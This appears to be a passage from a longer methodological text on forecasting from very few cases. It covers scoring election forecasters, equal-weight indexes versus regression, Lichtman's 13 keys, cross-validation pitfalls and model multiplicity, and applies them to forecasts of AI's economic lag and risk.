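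Forecasts of which party would win are even harder to rank after one election, because when the favourite wins, the most confident forecaster always gets the best score. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, ranked his own team first because it had given the Democrats a 98 percent chance of winning the House. The statistician Nate Silver's site had given them 96 percent, the betting market Polymarket 94.5 and Decision Desk HQ 84. Someone who had declared the result certain would have beaten them all. On the Senate, Morris came second because he had said 79 percent and Silver 82. A forecaster who exaggerates every favourite's chances will therefore score well until an underdog wins.

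A model that forecast the latest election accurately may not do well on later ones. In 1992, Campbell's and Abramowitz's models both came within about half a point, so a reader could reasonably have trusted either. Over the next six elections, Campbell's forecasts missed by an average of 2.6 points and Abramowitz's by 2.0, while a forecast of an even split missed by 2.2. Anyone who now prefers Quinn and colleagues' equation can test it by leaving it unchanged for the 2030 midterms and comparing its forecast with the average loss.

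## Do equal weights beat fitted weights when cases are few?

If a forecaster doubts that a dozen elections can show how much growth matters compared with approval, she can give every predictor the same weight instead of estimating separate weights. Psychologists were combining test scores this way a century ago, and *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) quotes one who concluded in 1936 that "weighting is not worth the trouble."

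The method has four steps:

1. Choose the predictors from theory or earlier research, without looking at the outcomes.
2. Decide the direction of each one, meaning whether more of it should raise or lower the outcome, and reverse the sign of those that lower it.
3. Put them on a common scale by subtracting each predictor's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that dollars and percentages count alike.
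4. Add them up.

The sum of the equally weighted predictors is an index that ranks the cases. To get a forecast in years or percentage points, the analyst fits a line relating the outcome to the index. This means estimating only a slope and a constant, however many predictors the index includes.

In the table of five technologies, both scores happen to have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Rebuilding should lengthen the lag and a fast price fall should shorten it, so the index is simply the first score minus the second. Least squares then gives

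years = 40 + 12.5 × (rebuilding − price fall)

With equal weights, AI's scores of 4 and 5 give a forecast of 27.5 years. The original equation gave five years because its fitted weight for the fall in price was four times its weight for rebuilding.

### Dawes's comparisons

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the method famous. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he called a model "improper" if its weights were not chosen to fit the data as well as possible. He compared such models with human judges and with regression, which fits weights by least squares. The table shows the correlation between each set of predictions and the outcomes, where 1 is perfect.

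| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
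| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not reported |

To build the random-weight models, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan fixed the direction of each predictor and drew its weight at random, 10,000 times for each dataset. On average, even these models did at least as well as the judges, and equal weights beat the judges in every dataset.

The comparison with regression is based on less evidence. Two rows use the same students and grades, so there are only three separate tests. Equal weights won two and clearly lost the third, which had by far the most data, with 78 patients for each of its 11 predictors. The student sample had nine cases per predictor. Dawes's rule of thumb was that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do.

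A sum can work well even when the true relationship isn't a sum. The experimenters set each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and grayness in pairs and adding the products, yet a plain sum of the three features correlated 0.97 with that value. Sums work well in such cases because increasing any feature always raises the value.

Dawes concluded that people, including experts, are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He and Corrigan thought the trick was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add." Dawes describes a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival.

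### Why ignoring real differences can help

Equal weights are almost certainly wrong, since predictors hardly ever matter exactly equally, and this introduces a bias. But the analyst doesn't estimate them from her sample, so they can't reflect chance patterns in it. According to Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, equal weights can beat fitted weights when the errors in the fitted weights are larger than the true differences in importance.

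The bias is usually small. If two predictors X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8. Dawes called this a "flat maximum" because small departures from the best weights reduce accuracy only slightly. Wainer's *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) proved that equal weights can replace fitted ones under very general conditions with almost no loss of accuracy, even on the sample used to fit the weights.

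The earlier case of eight observations and three predictors shows how much the analyst gains in return. Let s² be the noise variance that remains with the ideal weights, and u² the larger variance that remains with equal weights. On a new case, the regression formula gives an expected squared error of 2.25s² for fitted weights. The index counts as a single predictor, so the same formula gives it 1.35u². The index wins unless u² is more than 2.25/1.35, or 5/3, times s². For n cases and k predictors, it wins if

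u² ÷ s² < (n − 3) ÷ (n − k − 2)

Suppose the three predictors are uncorrelated, the ideal weights explain half the variance of the outcome, and the true weights are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. Equal weights then explain 43 percent of the variance instead of 50, which makes u² about 1.14 times s². The index has an expected squared error of 1.54s², nearly a third less than the 2.25s² for fitted weights. The fitted equation was no better than the average of past outcomes in this example, so the index beats both. Even if only one of the three predictors mattered, the index would tie with the fitted equation and the average.

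### How many cases does regression need?

Dana and Dawes (2004) ran a much larger comparison in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*. They drew samples from large real and simulated datasets, estimated weights from each sample, and checked which weights predicted best across the whole dataset. Equal weights beat regression when there were fewer than 100 observations per predictor. That threshold is at least five times the one in Dawes's earlier rule. They concluded that "regression coefficients should almost never be used for social science predictions."

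Minimally Sufficient's *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), a statistician's blog post, accepts the advice for small, noisy datasets but criticises the study for testing on data that included the sample used for fitting. Any effect of that overlap would favour regression, so it doesn't weaken the result. *Simpler Isn't Better* (Nelson, 2018), a dissertation that partly replicated the simulations, presents a stronger challenge. When Nelson restricted the simulations to values plausible in social science, equal weights often performed quite differently. He advised researchers to keep regression unless they have strong prior knowledge of how the predictors and the outcome are related.

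Both can be right, because the answer depends on the data. *A Geometric Analysis of When Fixed Weighting Schemes Will Outperform Ordinary Least Squares* (Davis-Stober, 2011) derives the answer as a function of sample size, noise and predictability. The formula above is a simple version. This table shows how many cases fitted weights need to perform as well as equal weights when three predictors have true weights of 3, 2 and 1.

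| Share of variance truly explained | Uncorrelated predictors | Predictors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 cases | 55 cases |
| 10% | 131 cases | 455 cases |

Regression needs more data to beat equal weights when the outcome is noisy, because its weights are then harder to estimate. It also needs more when the predictors overlap, because misjudging their relative importance then reduces accuracy less. The 55 cases are 18 per predictor, which is consistent with Dawes's rule, while the 455 are 152 per predictor, more than even the later figure. Nobody has 19 past technological revolutions to fit a model to, so for AI forecasts fitted weights would do worse than equal weights in every cell.

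Tests on real data mostly favor equal weights when cases are few. *Simple Regression Models* (2017) compared simple and state-of-the-art methods on 60 datasets and found that equal weights routinely outperformed the state-of-the-art methods, especially with little training data. No simple method did well on every dataset, though, and an analyst with five cases can't tell which one suits her problem. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) cites an estimate that an investor choosing among 50 assets would need about five centuries of data before calculated weights reliably beat equal shares.

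### Equal weights in election forecasts

Election models are fitted to small samples, for which Dawes recommended equal weights. In *Predicting Presidential Elections with Equally Weighted Regressors*, Cuzán and Bundrick (2009) tried equal weights in Fair's equation and in the fiscal model, a related equation that includes government spending. Equal weights improved both models' forecasts most of the time.

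Graefe (2015), in *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors*, extended the comparison to nine US models and the ten elections from 1976 to 2012. Equal weights were more accurate for six of the nine models and reduced error by 5 percent on average. Graefe, Green and Armstrong (2019), in *Accuracy gains from conservative forecasting*, found a 6 percent reduction across 19 models from ten countries when predicting each election with weights estimated from the others. An earlier draft, Graefe, Green and Armstrong (2015), *Do econometric models provide more accurate forecasts when they are more conservative?*, has results for individual models, including these five.

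| Model | Elections | Predictors | Average miss with fitted weights | Average miss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, US | 25 | 7 | 2.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Abramowitz, US | 17 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Campbell, US | 17 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Holbrook, US | 16 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Magalhães and Aguiar-Conraria, Portugal | 11 | 3 | 3.2 | 5.8 |

Among the US models, Fair's equation gained the most from equal weights, as the formula would suggest, because it has the most weights to estimate. But equal weights nearly doubled the error of the Portuguese model, whose fitted equation explained 94 percent of the variance in 11 elections. When the noise is small, even a modest mistake in the weights can multiply the remaining variance several times.

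With equal weights, a forecaster can also use more predictors than she has elections, which isn't possible with least squares. Graefe put all 27 variables from the nine models into one index, and it missed the ten results by an average of 1.3 points. Its error was 48 percent below the typical model's and 29 percent below the best model's. A forecast of an even split would have missed by about 3.5 points.

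The index is probably less accurate than its 1.3-point miss suggests. By 2012 the modelers had seen nearly all of these elections, and Graefe and colleagues acknowledge that most had revised their models at least once, usually after a bad forecast. An index built from the surviving variables benefits from that hindsight even though nobody fitted its weights. The 5 and 6 percent reductions are much smaller but more trustworthy, because both sides of those comparisons used the same predictors. Most of the improvement came from including more information. Averaging the forecasts of eight US models did nearly as well, missing by 1.5 points over 15 elections, compared with 1.3 for an index of their variables.

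### Lichtman's 13 keys

The best-known equal-weight forecast of US elections is a checklist that the historian Allan Lichtman and the geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok adapted from an earthquake-prediction method in 1981. It has 13 true-or-false statements, called keys, about the state of the country and the candidates. Each true key favours the president's party, and all keys count equally. If six or more are false, the checklist predicts that the party will lose, but it doesn't give a vote share or a probability.

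Lichtman has used the 13 keys in every election since 1984, and people still argue about his score. He predicted a Gore win in 2000 and counts it as a success because Gore won the popular vote. He predicted a Trump win in 2016 and counts that as a success too, although Trump lost the popular vote. The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman is Famous for Correctly Predicting the 2016 Election* argues that the keys failed that year. The same outlet's *Allan Lichtman Says He Changed What the 13 Keys Predicted for 2016* quotes an interviewer who asked him about the inconsistency the day after the vote. Lichtman answered that the keys had favoured the defeat of the party in power, and that Trump's unusual candidacy had been a second force in the election.

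In 2024 he said that Harris would win, and she lost both the popular vote and the Electoral College. He was wrong in 2016 and 2024 if we score him on the popular vote throughout, or in 2000 and 2024 if we score him on the presidency, so either way he got nine out of 11 right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least nine right about 3 percent of the time, but a coin toss is a weak benchmark. Always picking the president's party to win the popular vote would have been right in seven of the 11 elections, and a forecaster with that success rate would get at least nine right about 17 percent of the time.

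Some of the keys are matters of fact, but others, such as whether a candidate is charismatic, depend on who judges them. Working Immigrants' *The Lichtman test and the Trump victory* (2024), a blog post, argues that Lichtman scored his own test wrongly. Its author counted seven keys against Harris, so he and Lichtman must have disagreed about at least two. He also thought Trump needed seven keys, when six are enough. He says he reached his verdict in mid-October, but he wrote the post after the election, when the right answers were easier to see.

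Lichtman instead blamed misinformation. He told FOX 5 DC, in *Allan Lichtman made the wrong presidential prediction in 2024* (2024), that the keys assume a rational, pragmatic electorate and that misinformation had undermined it. A defender of the keys can therefore blame either the voters or the scoring for any miss. An analyst who scores past technologies has the same freedom, but she can limit it by publishing her scores and rules in advance.

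### Pulling weights part of the way

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between fitted and equal weights. In a blog post that borrows Dawes's title, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests a prior that pulls the weights toward one another. He writes each weight as

weight = a × g

Here a is the common size of the weights, estimated from the data, and g is a multiplier for each predictor, with a prior centred on 1. If the prior's standard deviation is zero, every multiplier is 1 and the weights are equal. If it is very large, the data determine the multipliers, as in ordinary regression. Gelman proposed a small value such as 0.2, though he said he had never tried the idea. With that value, most weights would be expected to fall within about 40 percent of the common size.

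De Rooij and colleagues tried something similar with questionnaire data, predicting symptoms of depression from nine habits of thought, such as self-blame. In this one dataset, pulling the weights toward equality gave a squared error of 88.45 on held-out people, 4 percent lower than the 92.16 from the usual method of pulling them toward zero.

The difference between moving weights toward equality and moving them toward zero is larger in the election models. In the 2019 study, moving the weights halfway to equality reduced the average miss by 7 percent, while moving them halfway to zero increased it by 15 percent. Ordinary shrinkage, which moves weights toward zero, allows for predictors that don't matter, whereas moving them toward equality treats every predictor as relevant. That suits the election models because political scientists had already selected the variables for their relevance,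 but it would work very badly if the predictors were random numbers.

Graefe and colleagues recommend averaging the forecasts from the fitted equation and the index, partly because this is easy to do. For AI's lag, the average of 5 and 27.5 years is about 16 years. A fixed rule is sensible here because five cases are too few to estimate how far to move the fitted forecast toward the index forecast.

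### What equal weights can't fix

Equal weights work well only if the analyst knows whether each predictor raises or lowers the outcome. Suppose three uncorrelated predictors matter equally and together explain half the variance, and the analyst has eight cases. If she gets all three directions right, her equal-weight index has an expected squared error of 1.35s². If she gets one wrong, the error rises to 2.55s², which is worse than using fitted weights or predicting the average of past outcomes. Unlike the index, regression can correct a wrong guess about direction when the data are good enough.

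Irrelevant predictors do less damage, but they dilute the index. Adding three useless predictors to the three good ones halves the share of variance the index explains and raises the expected squared error to about 2.03s². Harford makes the same point about Dawes's simplest model, which predicted whether couples were happy from how often they had sex minus how often they argued. The choice of those two variables already reflected expertise, and an irrelevant variable, such as rainfall in Nigeria, would not have worked.

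Choosing predictors after seeing the outcomes brings back overfitting, even if no weights are fitted. With twenty candidate features, an analyst can make 380 two-feature indexes by adding or subtracting the features in each pair. If all the features were random, about five of these indexes would still explain more than 90 percent of the variance in five cases. Dawes may have made a small mistake of this kind. He notes that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, correctly classified 48 of 60 firms as solvent or heading for bankruptcy, which was better than the average loan officer did. But the study included five ratios, and he seems to have singled this one out after the results were known.

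Equal weights also don't protect a model against changes in the world. Lin and colleagues stress that the research on equal weights doesn't show that simple models do better in new environments, because a straight-line relationship can break down as easily as a complicated one. If falling prices sped up the spread of every past technology but hardly matter for AI, an index that includes price will be misleading whatever its weights.

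### Scoring technological transitions

For AI, an analyst would therefore first identify the predictors whose direction experts agree on. These depend on whether she is forecasting how fast AI will spread or how dangerous it will be.

| Predictor | Effect on years to broad productivity gains | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Faster fall in price | Shorter | Disputed, since attackers and defenders both get cheaper tools |
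| More rebuilding of workplaces | Longer | Probably lower, since governments get more time |
| Wider use in scientific research | Shorter | Disputed, since it could speed up both weapons and safeguards |
| More firms and countries able to build it | Probably shorter | Disputed, since misuse becomes easier but no one group holds all the power |

Few economists would dispute most of the second column, but most of the third is contested. An equal-weight index can't resolve disagreement about the direction of an effect, so equal weights are more promising for timeline models than for risk models.

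Even the agreed direction of each predictor's effect has to hold whatever values the other predictors take. Dawes listed this among the conditions for a linear model to work well. For example, if AI can redesign workplaces itself, a high score for rebuilding might add almost nothing to the lag.

The five technologies don't show which weights are better. With two predictors and five cases, the equal-weight index predicts better if its noise variance is less than twice that of the ideal weights. The estimates from the table are 178 and 42, a ratio of more than four, which favours the fitted equation. But the formula needs the true variances, which are hard to estimate reliably from so few cases. For the motor car, the index would predict 52.5 years, an error of 24.5, while the fitted equation was off by 17 and the plain average by 12. The analyst has to decide from outside knowledge whether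 price matters four times as much as rebuilding.

Without outcome data, the index can only rank technologies. AI scores −1, between computers at −2 and electrification at 0, so it should take longer than computers and less time than electrification to raise productivity. Converting that ranking into years requires the fitted slope, which gives a forecast of 27.5 years after AI's first practical use. The 95 percent prediction interval runs from 21 years before that first use to 76 years after it, so the forecast is imprecise even with equal weights. It also can't date the arrival of transformative AI, because all five cases are technologies that had already been built. An index for arrival would need to include technologies that failed to arrive.

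Converting a count of warning signs into a probability is harder still. If AI showed four out of five signs, the analyst could not treat that as an 80 percent risk. She would have to count how often past cases with four signs ended badly, and she might have one such case or none.

Dawes defended the use of correlations, which ignore whether predictions are too high or too low overall, by pointing out that most social decisions are choices among options. De Rooij and colleagues show that predictions can correlate perfectly with the true values and still all be wrong. If the true values are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and the predictions are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect, but each prediction is four too low. A correct ranking is enough for a university that wants its best applicants, but not for someone asking when AI will transform the economy, who needs an accurate date.

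Some decisions about AI do resemble the university's. In the 1970s, officials in Denver couldn't agree on how to weigh a police bullet's stopping power against the dangers of serious injury and of harm to bystanders. Researchers had ballistics experts score bullets on all three and gave the scores equal weight, and the city adopted a bullet that was better on each than the one it had been using. A regulator could rank AI systems for inspection the same way, without knowing the probability that any of them would cause a catastrophe, if experts agreed on whether each indicator meant more risk or less.

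## How can a model be tested when almost no cases can be held back?

An analyst with ten thousand cases can fit a model to half of them and test it on the rest. If she has only five technologies or a dozen elections, each case she sets aside makes the model's weights less accurate, and one or two test cases are too few to judge it by. The usual solution is to fit the model to all the cases but one, predict the one left out, and repeat this for every case.

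### Leaving out one case at a time

A leave-one-out test has four steps:

1. Remove one case.
2. Refit the model to the others.
3. Predict the outcome of the removed case and record the miss.
4. Put the case back and repeat for every other case.

Fitted to the table of five technologies without the printing press, the equation predicts a lag of 43 years for the printing press, while the table gives 60. Leaving out each technology in turn produces errors of 16.7, 10, 5, 16.7 and 10 years. Their average is 11.7 years, nearly three times the error of 4 years when the equation is fitted to all five. The equation is still more accurate than predicting the average lag of the other four technologies, which is off by 21 years in the same test.

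These five misses are not independent, because any two of the fitted equations share three cases. *Clever Methods of Overfitting*, a list of ways researchers fool themselves, warns against computing confidence intervals as if such errors were independent.

### Predicting only forwards

The leave-one-out test predicts each removed case from all the others, including later ones, so the computer helps predict the printing press. Later cases make the task easier, and a real forecaster doesn't have them. If lags have been getting shorter over the centuries, most removed cases fall between an earlier case with a longer lag and a later case with a shorter one. The model then only has to interpolate, whereas forecasting AI requires extrapolating beyond the last case.

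A rolling-origin test avoids this by predicting each case from earlier ones only. The equation for the five technologies has three numbers to estimate, so the test can't start until three cases are available. Fitted to the printing press, steam and railways, the equation predicts 12 years for electrification, which took 30. Refitted with electrification included, it predicts 22 years for computers, which took 12. The table compares the equation with simpler methods.

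| Method | Average miss, in-sample | Average miss, leave-one-out | Average miss, rolling-origin | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted equation | 4.0 years | 11.7 | 14.0 | 5 years |
| Price fall only | 4.8 | 8.3 | 16.8 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 8.0 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 27.5 |
| Average of known lags | 16.8 | 21.0 | 28.8 | 40 |
| Repeat the latest lag | | | 12.0 | 12 |

The fitted equation is best in-sample, price alone is best when one case is left out at a time, and repeating the latest lag is best when later cases are predicted from earlier ones. The last test most closely resembles the real task, but its result depends on only two technologies.

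A strict forward test also uses only outcomes that people knew at the time of the forecast. Someone in 1830 forecasting the effect of railways could not have used the lag between steam's introduction and its effect on productivity, because steam had not yet noticeably raised British productivity.

### Choosing predictors with the answers in view

Neither test works if the analyst has already used all the cases to choose her predictors. Suppose some of six past transitions led to a major war, and she searched through random features until she found one that matched all six outcomes. A leave-one-out test on that feature will be right six times out of six, because she chose it to fit every case, including whichever one the test removes.

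To test the method fairly, a researcher with six transitions has to repeat the whole search for a matching feature each time she holds one out, using only the other five. A random feature that matches those five will be right about the sixth only half the time, so she would expect about three correct predictions instead of six.

A researcher can have a computer repeat its search for predictors with one case held out, but she still knows about that case when she chooses which predictors the computer should consider. Anyone who knows that the First World War followed a long naval arms race will think of arms races as a predictor, even if that war is removed from the data.

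### Data that nobody had at the time

An analyst who tests a US presidential election model on the 1992 race today will probably use a revised figure for economic growth that no forecaster had that summer. The government first estimated second-quarter growth at 0.8 percent, and by 2014 it had revised the figure to 4.3 percent.

Kayser and Leininger (2015), in *Vintage errors*, measured how much this matters. They used three well-known presidential models and one of their own to make rolling-origin forecasts of each election from 1984 to 2012, once with growth figures as first published and once with the figures available in 2012.

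| Model | Average miss, first-published data | Average miss, 2012 data |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Beck and Tien | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Abramowitz | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Campbell | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Kayser and Leininger | 1.7 | 2.0 |

All four models looked worse when tested on the revised figures, even though those figures are more accurate. Kayser and Leininger infer that voters respond to the economy they hear about in the news, which reports the first estimates. The evidence for that explanation is indirect, and the sample is only eight elections. An analyst who tests a model on revised data can't assume she knows the direction of the bias.

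Forecasters usually fit their models to the latest revised figures for past elections and then enter the first estimate for the current year. When Kayser and Leininger imitated this practice, the errors were about the same as when they used first-published data throughout. Mixing the two kinds of data may matter more as the records get longer and the oldest figures go through more revisions, but Kayser and Leininger call their evidence for this only suggestive.

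Their own model also illustrates the previous problem. It had the smallest average error of the four, and it gives about three quarters of the weight on growth to the election year, in line with research published in 2014. The weights came only from earlier elections, but the design drew on research published after all the elections in the test had taken place.

Historical data on technology are even more exposed to hindsight. Roodman's rolling-origin test used only figures for earlier dates, but scholars reconstructed those figures centuries later. If they filled gaps by assuming steady growth between two guesses, a smooth curve will predict the filled values well. Hindsight can also affect the scores in the technology table. A historian who rates how much rebuilding was needed for steam power already knows how long steam took, and may score it higher for that reason.

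### Cases that reveal one another's outcomes

Leaving out a case is a weak test if closely related cases stay in. If an analyst removes Germany's industrial revolution but keeps Britain's and Belgium's, the remaining cases still contain much of the information the model is supposed to predict.

Testing a model on one removed case at a time can understate its error on new cases when the cases share a common influence. Suppose half the variance in Senate election results comes from a national mood that affects every race in a given year, and half is peculiar to each race. With 34 races a year, a model can estimate that year's mood almost exactly from the 33 races left after one is removed, so its expected squared error on the removed race is about 52 percent of the total variance. In a new election year there are no results from which to estimate the mood, so the error is close to 100 percent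 of the variance, about twice what the test implied.

The remedy is to leave out whole groups of related cases at once, such as every race in one year or both Second World War cases in Allison's list. This allows far fewer rounds of testing, but each round is closer to the real task of forecasting AI, which has no closely related case with a known outcome.

### A baseline that is wrong every time

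Even with independent cases and unbiased data, a leave-one-out test can make the baseline look worse than it is. Suppose three of six past transitions led to war and three did not, and the naive baseline predicts whatever happened in most of the other cases. Removing a war leaves two wars and three peaceful transitions, so the baseline predicts peace. Removing a peaceful transition likewise makes it predict war, so it gets all six cases wrong.

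Coin flips would be right about three times, so a model with no skill looks much better than the baseline. A rule that always predicts the opposite of the majority gets a perfect score.

Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem. A baseline equal to the share of wars among the other five cases gives a 40 percent chance of war when the removed case is a war and 60 percent when it is not. Its Brier score is 0.6², or 0.36, every time. A model that assigns 50 percent to every case scores 0.25, which gives it a skill score of 1 − 0.25/0.36 = 0.31, although it contains no information.

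A leave-one-out test is fair to the majority rule on average. Across all possible records of six fair coin tosses, the rule is right half the time, as it should be. It does well on lopsided records, such as five wars and one peaceful transition, and terribly on evenly split ones. But an analyst has only one record, and if it is evenly split, comparing a model with the majority rule is useless.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that holding out cases distorts some measures of accuracy however the cases are split. Removing a case always moves the average of the others in the opposite direction, so a model that predicts close to that average tends to rank the cases backwards. On random data, a model should rank a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one half the time. When they pooled the leave-one-out predictions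 of a standard regression method on such data, this happened only 23 percent of the time.

The bias was small in four re-examined medical applications, where the models had found real patterns. It matters most when the data contain few real patterns. Small samples need more shrinkage, but the bias favours models with less, so an analyst who uses such a measure to decide how far to shrink her weights will tend to shrink them too little.

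Austin and colleagues propose that each round also remove a case whose outcome is the opposite of the held-out case's. In the example with six transitions, removing a war and a peaceful transition together leaves two of each, so the baseline returns to 50 percent. A simpler precaution is to include a baseline that doesn't depend on the sample, such as a fixed 50 percent.

### 117 models and one record

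Even when an analyst avoids all these mistakes, many models may pass the test about equally well. In the technology table, the fitted equation and the equal-weight index differ by less than a year in the leave-one-out test and tie in the forward test, but one forecasts a lag of 5 years for AI and the other 27.5 years.

Statisticians call such a group of models a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which concerns predictions of whether offenders will reoffend, gives the usual definition. A model belongs to the set if

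its error on the data ≤ the best model's error + ε

where ε is a small margin that the analyst chooses. Listing every model in the set is generally impossible, so researchers explore part of it.

Rametta and Hare (2026), in *How Model Choice Obscures Forecast Uncertainty*, built 120 plausible versions of one model to forecast the 2026 Senate elections, with different weights on incumbency, each state's partisan lean and national conditions. Of these, 117 predicted the elections from 2010 to 2024 about equally well. Using data up to 19 August, their estimates of the chance of Democratic control ranged from 43.2 to 57.6 percent. The main version gave 50.6 percent, which on its own would not have shown readers this range.

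UC Davis's *How Confident Can Election Forecasters Be About Who Controls the Senate?* (2026) attributes about 89 percent of the spread to a single choice about how strongly the national mood affects individual races. The record covers 269 races. That may be enough to estimate the effect of incumbency, because each year has some races with an incumbent and some without, and the analyst can compare them. But every race in a given year has the same president and the same national economy, so the analyst can only learn what happens when national conditions change by comparing different years, and the record covers only eight.

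The same arithmetic applies to any average over all the races:

variance of the average = (national variance ÷ number of years) + (local variance ÷ number of races)

Suppose the national mood typically shifts all of a year's results by 3 points, and local factors typically shift each race by 6. The variance of the average is 9/8 + 36/269, or about 1.26. Doubling the number of races in the same eight years lowers it by 5 percent, while spreading the original 269 races over sixteen years lowers it by 45 percent.

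The Democrats won the Senate, but this is only weak evidence about which version of the model was right, because the most confident version had given them a probability only a third higher than the least confident one. They won 56 seats, the top of the main version's 90 percent interval of 45 to 56.

The 120 versions had the same basic structure, and a reader would call either end of their range, 43 to 58 percent, a toss-up. Separate teams disagreed more. A week before the vote, Rametta and Hare's updated model gave the Democrats a 61 percent chance, while Nate Silver's site finished at 82 percent. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) finds that equally accurate time-series models can also forecast different trajectories, and that comparing them one date at a time misses some of the disagreement.

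### How long would it take to rank the forecasters?

More elections would eventually separate good models from bad ones. Grimmer and colleagues calculated how long a forecaster needs to outperform a coin-flipping pundit, and also asked how long it would take to rank serious forecasters against one another.

A hypothetical, perfectly calibrated forecaster gives the favourite an 89 percent chance in every election. This forecaster would need 28 years to have a 95 percent chance of a better record than a rival who always says 50 percent. It would take 492 years against a rival who always says 80 percent, and 2,588 years against one who always says 85 percent.

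Grimmer and colleagues then simulated up to 4,000 years of state-by-state elections. They treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast as the exact truth and measured how long it took to tell that forecast apart from others. Using Brier scores for the states, they needed 56 years of elections to distinguish it from FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 forecast and 84 years to distinguish it from The Economist's. Using the average error in electoral votes, they needed more than 4,000 years to distinguish it from The Economist's.

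The estimate of how long it would take to test election forecasts uses assumptions that shorten the wait. Under these assumptions, the same election repeats every four years with the same polls and economy, voters never change, and one forecaster knows the true probabilities. In reality, both elections and forecasting models change over time.

Two forecasts that take 4,000 years to tell apart must be very similar, so someone who picks the worse one loses little. But AI timeline models that fit the same history can differ by decades, so picking the worse one can matter a lot.

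The main reply came from Andrew Gelman, who has helped build The Economist's forecasts. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he objects that Grimmer and colleagues compared forecasters with the coin-flipper only on whether they picked the winner. Forecasters also predict the margin, and nobody who looked at the economy in 1984 or the polls in 1996 would have called those elections a coin toss. Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, also wanted a test based on vote shares and suggested a tougher baseline, which predicts that each state will vote as it did last time. The economist Rajiv Sethi proposed having a virtual trader bet on each model's forecasts in a prediction market, and expected a coin-flipper to lose heavily.

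Grimmer and colleagues answered that a forecaster who picks the winner 85 percent of the time would still need 48 years, on average, to pull ahead of the coin-flipper, and longer to beat a pundit who recognises the obvious elections. Gelman accepted the point most relevant to choosing a model, writing that once the bad forecasts are gone, it is "pretty much impossible to choose between them on empirical grounds."

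A simple calculation supports both sides. Suppose two forecasters predict vote shares with independent, normally distributed errors, and we compare them over enough predictions that the better one has a 95 percent chance of having the smaller total squared error.

| Typical error of the better forecaster | Typical error of the rival | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 points | 7 | 28 |
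| 2 | 2.5 | about 55 | 220 |
| 2 | 2.2 | about 300 | 1,200 |

A forecast of an even split used to be off by 4 points or more, so we could show that a good model was better in about the length of a career. Now that elections are closer, it would take a couple of centuries. Ranking two good models takes even longer. Their errors are usually correlated because they use similar data, which makes the comparison easier, but even a correlation of 0.8 only lowers the figure in the last row to about 107 elections.

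When nobody can check calibration, forecasters can choose how uncertain to sound. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) discusses how incentives may influence that choice.

### Lucky records

People often judge forecasters by a run of successes instead. A coin-flipper calls five elections out of five correctly with probability 1/32, or about 3 percent, which seems too unlikely to be luck. But if 20 people each flip their own coins, the chance that at least one of them gets all five right is

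1 − (31/32)²⁰ = 47%

The public hears about the one with the perfect record, and the other 19 don't advertise.

Phillips, in *The 2026 Senate Forecast*, reports that his site, Race to the WH, correctly predicted the Senate majority in three straight election cycles. Someone flipping a coin would do that one time in eight. Call the Map's *Every forecast, side by side* (2026), which recorded the forecasts published on election morning, lists eight models, including his. If eight people guessed by flipping coins, there would be a 66 percent chance that at least one of them got all three right. Phillips also says that he came closest to the exact number of seats in 2022. A seat count is harder to guess than a winner, but some forecaster will come closest even if all of them are guessing.

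A perfect forecasting record can be evidence of skill, but how strong that evidence is depends on how common skill is. Suppose one forecaster in ten is skilled and picks the winner 90 percent of the time, while the others flip coins. Then someone with five correct calls out of five has a 68 percent chance of being skilled. If only one in a hundred is skilled, the chance is 16 percent. A model of AI timelines that matched a few early milestones should be discounted for the same reason, and the size of the discount depends on how many other models people built and forgot.

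### What AI forecasters can do now

An analyst with only a few past revolutions to test a model on can publish its forecasts before the outcome is known, which keeps her from adjusting the model to fit the result. Ebanks, Katz and King, in *forecasts for all US House and Senate seats in the 11/3/2026 election*, published their forecasts, data and methods before the vote and promised to evaluate them afterwards. They explain that academics "learn by making themselves vulnerable to being proven wrong." They also published versions with and without polls, so anyone can check whether the polls helped.

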